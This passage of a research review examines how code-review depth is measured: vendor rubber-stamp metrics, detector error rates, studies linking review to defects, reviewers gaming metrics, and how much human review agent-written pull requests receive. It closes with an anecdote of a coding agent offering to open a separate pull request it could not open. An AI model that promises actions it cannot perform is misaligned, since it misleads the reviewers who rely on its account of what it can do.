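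Waydev's *Rubber-Stamped PRs %* gives no rule for identifying rubber stamps, but it gives detailed advice on interpreting the rate. It describes 10% to 25% as "generally acceptable" and typical of teams that work well, and anything over 50% as a critical problem. Waydev's page for the matching count, *Total Rubber Stamped PRs*, treats the same 10% to 25% as a reason to investigate and associates anything over 25% with problems such as a breakdown of the review process. Both sets of bands mean little without the rule. The public GitHub projects in Reviewsaur's sample would be in Waydev's critical band if the rule counted all silent approvals, which were 62%, but near zero if it counted only approvals made faster than anyone could read.

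minware is the most open of the three. minware's *Thorough Review Rate (TRR)* defines the rate as developer days spent on pull requests with a substantive review, divided by developer days spent on all pull requests. In the example week from earlier, Mara's team merged five pull requests, and only her billing change and pull request D received inline comments. Suppose the billing change took five days of work, D took two, and the others took one each. The thorough review rate is then 7 out of 10 days, or 70%, although only 40% of the pull requests got a comment. Weighting by time makes some sense, because a day's mistakes matter less than a week's. But it also means that a team can approve dozens of small changes unread without much effect on the rate.

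A low thorough review rate can also come from missing reviews rather than empty ones. minware's *Code Review Practices* describes a companion metric, the share of development time spent on pull requests that received any review. If that share is 90% and the thorough review rate is 70%, then 20% of development time went into changes that received only bare approvals, assuming both metrics use the same total. That difference is closer to a rubber-stamp rate than either figure alone. minware's *Rubber-Stamp Reviews* suggests combining the thorough review rate with review speed and the merge success rate, but it gives no numeric thresholds. It also lists reviewers approving code they haven't read as a warning sign, but that is what the metrics are supposed to detect.

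Larridin publishes dashboards for public repositories. Larridin's *Find what is holding your coding agents back* puts the collection at 106 repositories and 47,450 merged pull requests. These dashboards, from the summer of 2026, list a rate of "substantive" reviews next to a rate of rubber-stamped ones:

| Repository | Substantive | Rubber-stamped | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zed, a code editor | 19% | 75% | 94% |
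| Plausible, a web analytics tool | 43% | 68% | 111% |
| LangChain, a framework for AI applications | 40% | 13% | 53% |

If the substantive-review and rubber-stamp rates have the same denominator, at least 11% of Plausible's pull requests were both substantively reviewed and rubber-stamped. This could happen if one reviewer comments and another approves silently, or if Larridin judges the final approval separately from earlier feedback. At LangChain, 47% of pull requests were neither substantively reviewed nor rubber-stamped.

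Zed's rubber-stamp rate is almost six times LangChain's, even though its most active reviewers write about ten times as many comments per review. Larridin lists 669 reviews and 630 comments for Zed's eight most active reviewers, and 570 reviews and 52 comments for LangChain's three most active. LangChain's median cycle time is one hour, but its time to first approval is nine hours, which suggests that many changes merged without waiting for approval. If Larridin counts only approved changes as rubber-stamped, those merges may explain LangChain's lower rate.

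Larridin's *Understand the work behind the metric* (2026) gives formulas and weights for several other metrics but none for these two. The loose definition in the table above comes from a Larridin post that compares the company's data with a competitor's. The post also mentions a 30% rise in rubber-stamping, but a note in the post describes the figures as placeholders that need validation before publication, so they aren't evidence of a rise.

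Other products use different units. Appfire's *Thoroughly reviewed PRs* is the share of merged pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, where Appfire classes the comment as "regular" or "robust". Code Climate's Velocity calculates the share of changed files that received a comment in the first round of review, according to McGill's help page *Review Coverage*. A pull request with one first-round comment on one of its ten files would score 10% on Velocity's measure and could count as thoroughly reviewed on Appfire's.

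Rubber-stamp rates of 20% for one team and 40% for another, reported by different vendors, therefore don't show that the second team reviews less carefully. A team can still follow one vendor's rate over time, provided the vendor doesn't change its rule. None of the vendors' descriptions gives the error rates a customer would need to estimate superficial approvals from the reported rate.

### What error rates do to the count

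Take a hypothetical set of 1,000 approvals, 200 of them superficial. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of superficial approvals, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it leaves 80% of careful ones alone. It then produces these results:

| | Superficial | Careful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 640 | 700 |
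| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 300 approvals, of which only 140 (47%) are superficial. It classifies 78% of all approvals correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because careful approvals outnumber superficial ones four to one. The share of correct flags falls as superficial approvals become rarer. It would be 78% if half of all approvals were superficial, but about 16% if only 5% were.

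Reporting the flagged share as the rubber-stamp rate would give 30%, half as much again as the true 20%. But if the analyst knows the error rates, they can work backwards. Let *p* be the true share of superficial approvals, *f* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flags consist of correctly flagged superficial approvals and wrongly flagged careful ones:

*f* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

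Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction gives the right total but doesn't identify which 200 approvals were superficial.

The estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the true specificity were 85% instead of 80%, the same 300 flags would imply that 27% of approvals were superficial, and at 75% they would imply 11%. A random labelled sample of 200 approvals, 160 of them careful, estimates the specificity only to within about six percentage points. The team also needs enough approvals, because dividing by 0.50 doubles the random error in the flagged share. With 1,000 approvals, the estimate has a margin of error of about six points even if the error rates are known exactly. With 50 approvals,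 the margin is about 25 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

Changes in the flagged share also need careful interpretation. If it rises from 30% to 35%, the formula gives a rise in superficial approvals from 20% to 30%. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount if people reviewed as carefully as before and specificity fell from 80% to about 74%. Specificity could easily fall if the team took up pair programming or started submitting smaller, simpler changes. A team that tracks its rate for years should therefore label a new sample from time to time.

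For individual reviewers, the correction can be badly wrong. With this detector, a reviewer who never rubber-stamps will collect ten flags on average over 50 approvals, and one who rubber-stamps a fifth of them will collect 15. By chance, about 6% of careful reviewers will collect 15 or more flags and look at least as bad as the reviewer who rubber-stamps.

More data won't reliably reduce that overlap, because the 80% specificity is a team average and some people's work triggers false alarms more often than others'. Suppose one reviewer co-writes half of the code they approve and reads the rest carefully. The detector flags the half they helped to write, and the formula turns this into a rubber-stamp rate of 60%, when the true rate is zero. Another thousand approvals would narrow the uncertainty around that 60% without correcting it.

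A team-wide estimate avoids this problem as long as the labelled sample represents the team's work, because the sample already includes that reviewer's false alarms in the right proportion. Flags on individual approvals are still useful for choosing which changes to reread. If the second reading finds a serious bug in code that a colleague approved in four minutes, the team can fix it without having to determine whether the colleague read it.

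## Whether the measures predict defects and review quality

A detector can apply its rule perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. To find out whether a proxy tracks review depth, researchers have to compare it with something better, and they have used three standards:

- **Expert judgement.** Someone reads the review, or the author who received it rates it. Raters who see only the public record can't detect silent reading.
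- **Planted defects.** Researchers put known defects into code and count how many of them reviewers find. The count is reliable, but the setting is artificial.
- **Defects after release.** This is what most teams care about, but it depends on much more than review.

Most of the evidence uses the third standard. That standard can be too crude to detect a real difference, which may be why Gön and colleagues found no difference in reopened issues.

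### Coverage, haste and discussion in Qt, VTK and ITK

To test whether poorly reviewed code has more defects after release, McIntosh and colleagues devised the rule that flags approvals at over 200 lines an hour. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of source files), they calculated several review measures and counted the defects fixed in the six months after release. They used regression to estimate how the number of defects varied with each review measure among components of similar size, defect history and authorship.

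| Share of a component's changes that... | Qt 5.0.0 | Qt 5.1.0 | VTK | ITK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| had a review | Fewer defects | No clear link | Fewer defects | No clear link |
| had only the author's approval | More defects | No clear link | Not tested | No clear link |
| got approval at over 200 lines an hour | No clear link | More defects | Not tested | No clear link |
| had no discussion | More defects | More defects | Not tested | More defects |

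The last three rows cover only components with full review coverage, and VTK had just eight of those. A lack of discussion was the only measure with a consistent result. Haste mattered in one release out of three, and lowering the limit to 100 lines an hour made little difference.

The study's best-known estimate is that low participation is associated with up to five additional defects. This applies to Qt 5.0.0 components where the author alone approved at least 84% of the changes. The researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a reported five could be a prediction of 4.1. They also report that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component has at least one defect once coverage falls below 60%. Because of the rounding, this only means that the prediction rises above zero at that point.

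The coverage result is also fragile. In Qt 5.1.0, 11% of the components with full coverage had a defect after release, compared with 35% of the others. Despite this large difference, coverage had no clear effect in the regression for that release. In Qt 5.0.0, the rates were 18% and 23%, which is not a significant difference, but coverage did have an effect in the regression. In ITK, components with full coverage had defects more often than the others, 16% compared with 4%. The result evidently depends a lot on which other variables the analyst includes.

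### Why the replication reached a different conclusion

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, extended the analysis to reviewers' expertise and again found a significant link between review and software quality. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) replicated that study in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* McIntosh gave them the original Qt data, and they added data from six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

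They fitted each model with and without the review measures and compared the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in defects that a model accounts for:

| Model | Qt 5.0 | Qt 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with review measures | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Replication, with review measures | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Replication, without review measures | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Removing every review measure from the replication's models lowered their fit by only 0.01 or 0.02. The drop was also minimal for Chrome. In Qt 5.1, the fit of the two teams' models differs by 0.20 on the same data, ten times as much as the review measures contributed.

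The teams' models differ mainly because the teams selected different variables. Many of the candidate variables are correlated, since a large directory tends to have more authors, changes, reviews and past defects. When two are highly correlated, the analyst keeps one and drops the other, and the choice is partly subjective. For Qt 5.0, McIntosh and colleagues dropped prior defects as redundant, while Krutauz and colleagues kept them and found a significant effect. Error-prone directories may also have more changes that nobody discussed, so if a model leaves out prior defects, a lack of discussion can appear to predict defects that the directory's history would have predicted anyway.

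The teams also asked somewhat different questions. In the replication, several review measures had statistically significant effects but added little to the overall fit. McIntosh told the replicators that he didn't expect review measures to outperform traditional ones such as size. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears, but it still matters for predicting defects from review data. For example, discussion length was influential in Qt but insignificant in Chrome.

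Krutauz and colleagues next tried a Bayesian network, a model that maps which variables depend on which others. A variable has a direct link to defects if it still helps predict them once the others are known. When they combined all the data, only prior defects, size and the number of minor authors (people who made less than 5% of a component's changes) had direct links. They conclude that review measures affect defects only indirectly.

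In the network for the two Qt releases together, the number of undiscussed changes did have a direct link to defects after release. Such defects appeared in 41% of directories with two or more undiscussed changes, compared with 7% of those with none. But this measure is a count, whereas the 2014 study used a proportion, and a busy directory will have more undiscussed changes however well people review it. Each variable in the network was also sorted into only two or three levels, which could hide weaker links.

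The replication is good evidence that review measures add little to a defect forecast that already uses size and history, but it doesn't show that review has no effect. If reviewers have neglected a directory for years, its count of prior defects already includes the resulting defects, so controlling for that count removes part of the effect of poor review. Review coverage also can't explain much of the variation in Qt's defects, because about 90% of its components have full coverage.

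### Results from Sony Mobile, Mozilla and GitHub

The measures predicted defects even less well at Sony Mobile. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (2016), by Shimagaki, Kamei, McIntosh and colleagues, applied them to about 20,000 changes to the company's smartphone software. Adding coverage, haste, review time or discussion length did not improve a model that predicted which components would have defects.

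Three other measures did help, though not much: the share of a component's changes that Sony's own developers had made, how much a patch's size varied between revisions, and how often the author was the only person to test a change. Given one defective and one clean component, the basic model would rank the defective one as riskier about 81% of the time, and the full model about 84%.

The researchers asked Sony's engineers why the standard measures failed. Teams often sat together and discussed changes in person, which left no comments. Engineers also reviewed urgent fixes first, so a small change could wait longer than a large one. All 25 senior engineers in a follow-up survey agreed that priorities might make review time a meaningless measure.

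*Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, examined 28,127 reviews of individual changes that entered Mozilla's main repository in 2013. It used the SZZ algorithm, which finds the lines that each bug fix removed or replaced and attributes the bug to the earlier change that last touched them. By this method, 54% of the reviews had missed a bug.

The 54% is probably too high. Mozilla's tracker stored feature requests alongside bugs, and the researchers treated all of them as bugs. If a developer rewrote a line to add a feature, SZZ could wrongly flag the previous change to that line as the source of a bug. In a manual check of 429 suspect changes, 9% altered only comments, blank lines or formatting.

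Comparisons between reviews are more useful than the total. The coefficients apply to logarithms, so the table below translates them into percentage points, assuming natural logarithms and holding the other variables in each model constant:

| Difference between two reviews | Chance of a missed bug |
| --- | --- |
| Patch of 200 lines instead of 100 | +7 points |
| Reviewer with 10 pending requests instead of none | +4 |
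| Reviewer with 1,000 past reviews instead of 10 | −6 |
| 3 people commenting instead of 1 | −9 |
| 9 comments by the reviewer instead of 1 | +2 |

In the last two rows, reviews with more people in the discussion tended to miss fewer bugs, but those with more comments by the reviewer tended to miss slightly more. This makes comment counts a questionable measure of review quality. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation, so none of these measures can identify which particular reviews missed something.

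*Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, a study of six releases of Qt and OpenStack, supports the result on experience. Modules with a larger proportion of reviewers who lacked expertise in them were more likely to have defects after release. A count of distinct reviewers would not show this, because it counts a newcomer and the module's main developer equally.

The broadest study covers thousands of ordinary GitHub projects. Thompson's (2017) dissertation, *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, found that among 2,881 projects, ten additional unreviewed pull requests were associated with 3% more issues and 1.7% more security bugs, after controlling for size, age, popularity and the total number of pull requests. Thompson and Wagner published a version with 3,126 projects. According to its dataset page, *Code review regression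 analysis of open source GitHub projects*, a model estimated how many reported issues were security bugs.

These effects are tiny. The median project had two unreviewed pull requests and 47 issues. Going from two unreviewed pull requests to ten, the 75th percentile, would add about one issue. Thompson also found 9% fewer issues for each additional inline comment on a project's median pull request, but nearly every project had a median of zero, so this estimate depends on the few that had a higher one. Thompson counted any participation by a second person as review, including rubber stamps. If many of the "reviewed" changes were rubber stamps, the benefit of reading the code could be larger than these estimates.

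### Risky changes attract more review

A sensible team reviews risky changes more closely, and risky changes fail more often. Deep review can therefore appear to cause defects. In the following invented example, close review halves the chance of a defect in both kinds of change:

| | Close review | Light review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky changes with a defect | 24 of 160 (15%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
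| Routine changes with a defect | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| All changes with a defect | 26 of 240 (11%) | 48 of 760 (6%) |

Taken alone, the totals in the bottom row misleadingly suggest that close review nearly doubles the risk, because two thirds of the closely reviewed changes were risky to begin with, compared with one in twenty of the others.

Real data show the same pattern. In Chrome 39, Krutauz and colleagues found defects in 18% of the directories with fewer than ten reviews and in 70% of those with 36 or more. Thompson cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, in which files with security vulnerabilities had more reviewers per review than other files. These correlations don't imply that less review would mean fewer defects. The extra reviewer comments at Mozilla may likewise reflect concern about a patch, since a worried reviewer has more to write.

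Analysts can compare changes of similar size, in similar code, by similarly experienced authors. But some confounding will remain, because reviewers respond to things that aren't in the data, such as a confusing design or a colleague's warning. Confounding can also make review look more effective than it is. A careless team may review and test lightly, and an analyst without testing data will blame all of the resulting defects on the reviews.

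One result at Mozilla is more persuasive because the likely bias works against it. Patches that affected core infrastructure needed a "super review" by a particularly experienced developer. These patches were presumably riskier than average, but they were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to have a missed bug, after controlling for size and other factors. The developers who wrote them may also have been more careful than average, but this is still some of the better observational evidence that close review works.

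All of these studies cover code written before coding agents became common, and their control variables may not suit agent-written code. The number of minor authors was among the strongest predictors of defects in the replication, probably because it reflects unfamiliarity with the code. An agent that makes a tenth of the changes in every directory would count as a major author everywhere, whether or not it handles that code well. Linking review to defects in agent-written code would require redoing the validation, starting by determining which changes are risky.

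### Experiments with planted defects

Researchers can avoid much of the confounding by giving different reviewers the same code. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, six in Java and six in Python. The issues ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews, and the researchers recorded how they spent their time. The reviewers worked under three conditions:

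- They started from nothing.
- They started from a review that ChatGPT had written, using GPT-4.
- They started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared it themselves but presented it as automatic.

Developers who started with the ChatGPT review reported more low-severity issues than those who started without it, but no more high-severity ones, and they spent about as long on the task. A comment count would therefore have shown an improvement even though developers reported no more serious defects, and review time would have shown little difference.

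The reason seems to be where reviewers looked. Those without an automatic review commented on widely different parts of the code, while those with one mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned and kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a tool today would probably point reviewers to more of the serious defects. The result from the third condition depends less on the technology. Even with a complete list of the planted issues, reviewers saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

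The recordings also give a reading rate based on time actually spent reviewing, which pull request data lacks. The 72 reviews covered about 18,000 lines in more than 50 hours, or at most 360 lines an hour. That is within SmartBear's limit of 500, for short programs that needed no specialist knowledge. The experiment compares conditions, so it doesn't show that the slower reviewers within each condition found more.

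Thompson summarises an earlier experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues asked individual reviewers to inspect a web application with known and planted vulnerabilities. Nobody found all of them, and more experienced reviewers did not do significantly better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, with a correlation of 0.39. A reviewer may therefore leave many comments because they are good at finding problems, because they have a low threshold for reporting them, or both.

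Experiments with planted defects also have limits. In the ChatGPT experiment, most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, and only 22% of the Java issues and 36% of the Python issues were functional defects. A different mix might have favoured a different condition. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, so they were unlikely to approve code unread. Such experiments can test whether comments and time correlate with the quality of a review when someone does one, but they can't measure how often people skip the review.

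### Which comments authors find useful

Developers can judge whether review comments on their code helped them. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed seven Microsoft developers, who rated 145 comments on their own recent changes. They rated almost 69% useful or somewhat useful. They usually gave the top rating to comments that identified functional defects, but most comments concerned other things. They rated remarks about naming, indentation or typos somewhat useful to useful, because such remarks help with long-term maintenance.

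The developers had little use for false alarms, praise, or questions that a reviewer asked to understand the code. Such questions can be a sign of depth even when they aren't useful to the author. A reviewer who asks "Why does this retry three times?" has clearly read the code and is trying to follow it. The question doesn't help the author if the code is right, but an analyst looking for rubber stamps should count it as good evidence of attention.

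The interviews also suggested a better signal than the number of comments. After a useful comment, the author very often changed code near the lines it referred to. Bosu and colleagues used this and other signals to train a classifier, which they applied to about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company, then levelled off. The share was lower for changes that included more files.

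Analysts can approximate this signal on GitHub by checking whether a later commit changes the lines near an inline comment. By that test, Tomas's two comments on Mara's billing change would count for more than 20 comments she ignored. The test misses comments that prompt a change elsewhere, and it gives a renamed variable the same weight as a fix for double charging.

### When a measure becomes a target

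Everything so far assumes that reviewers aren't trying to influence the numbers. Once a manager rewards a high comment count or penalises fast approvals, reviewers have a reason to do so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value when people use it as a target.

Companies can easily create such targets, even by accident. Bird, Carnahan and Greiler (2015), in *Lessons Learned from Building and Deploying a Code Review Analytics Platform*, describe a system at Microsoft that calculates the time to first response, the time to sign-off, and the numbers of comments, revisions and sign-offs. It combines these measures with the employee database, so users can break them down by role, country or position in the organisational hierarchy. Development teams had repeatedly asked for data like this to monitor their own reviews, but a company could just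 as easily use it to rank the people on those teams.

The detector from the previous section shows how little effort evasion takes. It flagged Tomas because he approved a 420-line refund feature after five minutes without writing anything. He could have avoided the flag in several ways without reading a line:

- **Delay the click.** After 26 minutes, the implied rate falls below 1,000 lines an hour. He could open the pull request, have a coffee and then approve it.
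- **Write a filler comment.** "Maybe a clearer name here?" is not a stock phrase, so the approval no longer counts as silent.
- **Ask for smaller pull requests.** If the author splits the feature into nine parts, each has fewer than 50 lines and the detector ignores all of them.

Reviewers who delay an approval or add a pointless comment to score better make review worse, because the author has to wait longer or answer the comment. Making pull requests smaller to improve the score is harder to judge, since small pull requests are often good practice. Meta's guardrail, viewing time, would detect reviewers who took a break before approving only if they closed the page first.

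Gaming also invalidates previously measured error rates. The earlier example had 200 superficial approvals out of 1,000, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Suppose reviewers start waiting before they click, and the detector now misses half of the superficial approvals it used to catch. Its sensitivity falls to 35%, and the flagged share drops from 30% to 23%. An analyst who still applies the old error rates will calculate that superficial approvals have fallen from 20% to 6% of the total, although reviewers read no more code than before.

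Measures that depend on what happened to the code are somewhat harder to manipulate. A filler comment about a name counts as useful only if the author changes something nearby, though a cooperative author may well do that to end the discussion. A team can also ask a second person to check a random sample of approved changes for problems that a careful reviewer should have caught. A reviewer can't pass that check by waiting 26 minutes or adding a comment.

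## How agent-written pull requests are reviewed compared with human ones

Published estimates of how many merged agent pull requests get any feedback from another person range from about one in five to nearly all. Most of the variation comes from which pull requests researchers sampled and what they counted as a review. The estimates also depend on whether researchers count the operator, the person who gave the agent its task, as the change's author or its first reviewer.

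### Review coverage since mid-2025

Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked review month by month in their sample of 2,860 repositories. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which stayed near 14% throughout. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

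Whether a pull request was reviewed depended much more on the type of change for agents than for people. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of test changes, 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes went unreviewed, while the unreviewed rate for humans varied only from 8% for new features to 14% for changes to automated build and test pipelines. The researchers suggest that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. If so, an agent that mostly writes tests will appear under-reviewed compared with one that mostly fixes bugs, even in a project with a sensible review policy.

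The fall from over 50% to 12% overstates the improvement because the researchers count a pull request as reviewed if any person took part in its review thread, including the account holder who opened it. Review by other people grew only modestly.

A change in the mix of agents could also have lowered the rate. Suppose 70% of Codex's pull requests and 10% of other agents' are never reviewed. If Codex's share of agent pull requests drops from 70% to 5%, the combined no-review rate falls from 52% to 13%, even though review habits have not changed. Codex's early pull requests did often pass without discussion. Hasan and colleagues examined 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects and found that about 70% had no comments. Codex produced 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests without comments that were no longer open. The study has no human comparison group.

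Reviewers may still have looked at the code before making some of those silent decisions. Among Codex's silent pull requests, 47% of the rejected ones increased the number of issues flagged by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for quality problems, compared with 30% of the accepted ones. Hasan and colleagues conclude that code quality doesn't explain the decisions, partly because Claude Code showed the opposite pattern. But the four agents other than Codex had only 205 of these pull requests in total, so the Codex result deserves more weight. Even so, automatic tests could have done the screening instead of people.

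The no-review rate also depends on which average is used. Over the whole agent period, the mean of the projects' no-review rates in the Carnegie Mellon data is 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people, while the median project's rate is near zero for both in every month. The human rate is therefore 14%, 30.5% or near zero. For example, if one project merges 600 pull requests and another 250, all with review, and a third merges 150 without any, the pooled rate is 15%, the mean across projects is 33% and the median is zero.

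### The reversal: is the operator an author or a reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the review thread, and averaged the shares across projects:

| People in the review thread | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the account holder who opened it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
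| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

On a human pull request, the account holder wrote the change, so only the last two rows contain independent review. They add up to 48.0%. For agent pull requests, the total depends on who counts as the author:

- If the agent is the author, the operator is a second pair of eyes. Independent review is then 40.1% + 4.6% + 20.8% = 65.5%, well above the human rate.
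- If the agent is a tool, the operator is the author and the 40.1% drops out. That leaves 4.6% + 20.8% = 25.4%, about half the human rate.

It may be that only some of the operators in the second row examined the code as an independent reviewer would. If their share is *x*, the independent review rate for agents' code is 25.4% + 40.1% × *x*, which reaches the human 48.0% when *x* is 0.56. Agents' code therefore gets at least as much independent review as people's only if more than half of these operators reviewed it this way. That seems doubtful, because account holders also comment when they aren't reviewing independently. In 21.5% of human pull requests, the account holder is the only person in the thread, so their remarks can't be independent review. Some of the 40.1% probably consists of the same kind of remark, such as a note about a related issue.

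The right reading depends on what the review is for. An operator who didn't write the code may well find defects in it, so there is a case for counting the operator as a reviewer when the goal is to find defects. If the goal is to have a second person check each change, the agent has to count as a tool. Otherwise one person can request, approve and merge a change alone, and nobody else learns about it.

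The researchers compared the agent and human shares of operator-only threads within each of 1,553 projects, and the agent share still tended to be higher. The gap therefore isn't just a result of agents being popular with people who work alone. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation, according to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size.

Excluding pull requests that nobody reviewed makes the results look better. The researchers took only agent pull requests with some human participation and calculated, for each project in each month, the share of threads that included someone besides the account holder. That share was 100% in roughly half of the project-months. This is consistent with the 25.4% figure because some projects routinely involve a second person and others almost never do.

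### Bot accounts and developers' accounts

The operator's role also explains much of the most extreme result in this literature. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human pull requests from the same repositories and periods to the AIDev dataset. They divided agent-authored pull requests by the type of account that opened them, and counted those without a comment or review from any person other than the creator. Their figures for merged pull requests work out as follows:

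| Opened by | Merged | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A person, with an agent's help | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| A person, with no agent detected | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

Agent-written pull requests appear to get either far more attention than human-written ones or far less. Pooling the first two rows gives a no-feedback rate of 64%, which isn't representative of either group.

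Part of the contrast arises because comments by a pull request's creator don't count as feedback. Farrag (2026) explains in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, while those by Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor appear under the developer's own account. If a developer asks Copilot for a change on GitHub, the bot is the creator, so her comments count. If she uses Codex and opens the pull request under her own name, the same comments don't count. She may also have read and corrected Codex's code before opening the pull request, which leaves her with nothing to write there.

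Gao and colleagues found that among developers who used an agent and had no earlier code in the project, 87% of merged pull requests had no feedback from another person, compared with 61% for developers in the top half by code ownership. The first group may include regular contributors as well as newcomers, because the researchers measured ownership just before each project's first agent-written pull request. Anyone who joined later counts as having no earlier code, even after becoming a regular. This group's pull requests also merged in about four hours on average, which suggests that many of these developers had permission to merge their own work.

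The paper describes the reverse pattern for human pull requests, with newcomers getting the most feedback. Newcomers did get the most reviews on average, but their pull requests were also more likely to get no feedback at all (23%, compared with 15% for the top half).

### What the studies count as a review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* also used AIDev but found almost no difference in human participation. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people commented on 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. Across all of AIDev's popular repositories, people commented on only 15.9% of agent pull requests, so limiting the sample to repositories with both kinds nearly doubles the rate.

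The human baseline in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* is far below that of Gao and colleagues, who found outside feedback on about 80% of merged human pull requests. Different definitions of review probably explain most of the gap. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it. It also appears to leave out inline comments, because its total of 39,122 comments on agent pull requests exactly matches the number of top-level comments in AIDev. If so, a pull request that received only inline comments and an approval would also count as unreviewed.

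| Source | Pull requests | Evidence of human review | No human review: agent | No human review: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged, pooled | Any person in the review thread | Over 50% | About 14% |
| The same, February 2026 | Merged, pooled | The same | About 12% | About 14% |
| The same, whole agent period | Merged, mean across projects | The same | 34.5% | 30.5% |
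| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Merged or not, shared repositories, to August 2025 | A comment by a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, developers' accounts | Merged, AIDev period | A comment or review by someone other than the creator | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| The same, bot accounts | Merged, AIDev period | The same | 1.7% | 19.8% |

These rows don't contradict one another. The AIDev studies describe the first months of widespread agent use, when Agarwal and colleagues also found many unreviewed merges. Results from sources that mix both account types also depend on how many pull requests came from each. For current practice, the February 2026 figures are the best available on review coverage, but the thread table is more relevant to independent review.

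In the shared repositories, people were the only commenters on 8.1% of the agent pull requests that had comments, compared with 25.2% of the human ones. AI systems were the only commenters on more than half of each group. A coverage rate that counts AI comments will therefore be much higher than one that counts only human comments. With AI comments included, coverage was 71.1% for agent pull requests and 65.5% for human ones, but people commented on fewer than half of the pull requests counted as covered.

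### Comments and commands to agents

In the Carnegie Mellon data, 50.2% of agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. A gap remains after adjusting for size, with 27.8% of agent pull requests and 34.5% of human ones receiving more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines.

Many of the comments people write on agents' pull requests are commands to an AI agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* used text patterns to sort human comments into commands to an AI agent, messages related to other automation (such as a command to rerun the tests) and everything else. Commands to agents made up 25.92% of human comments on agent pull requests and 1.63% of those on human pull requests. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the patterns had sorted 96.5% of them correctly.

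A simple comment count hides most of the difference in human feedback. The paper's totals give these averages for the shared repositories:

| Comments by people, per pull request | Agent | Human | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.66 | 0.79 | −17% |
| Without commands to agents and automation messages | 0.43 | 0.74 | −42% |

But removing every command can also remove review comments. "@copilot rebase" requires no reading, but "@copilot fix the missing null check" is a review comment addressed to an agent, and the patterns can put both in the same group. Some of the remaining comments, such as "lgtm" and "thanks", aren't substantive either. An analyst who wants to measure depth should remove only commands that don't mention a problem in the code.

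Review conversations about agents' code can be longer even when there are fewer of them. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 inline review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations that people started were 11.8% longer on agent-written code than on human-written code. The result is based on 6,519 conversations about agents' code, or 2.3% of the total. It also covers mainly agents with bot accounts, because the researchers identified the author from the account that opened the pull request.

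The 11.8% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, and the count includes the agent's replies. About two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with such a reply, so people wrote at most 1.3 of the 1.97 comments on average. The extra length probably comes more from agents replying to nearly everything than from reviewers examining the code more deeply. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, and the reviewer then found out that it couldn't open one.

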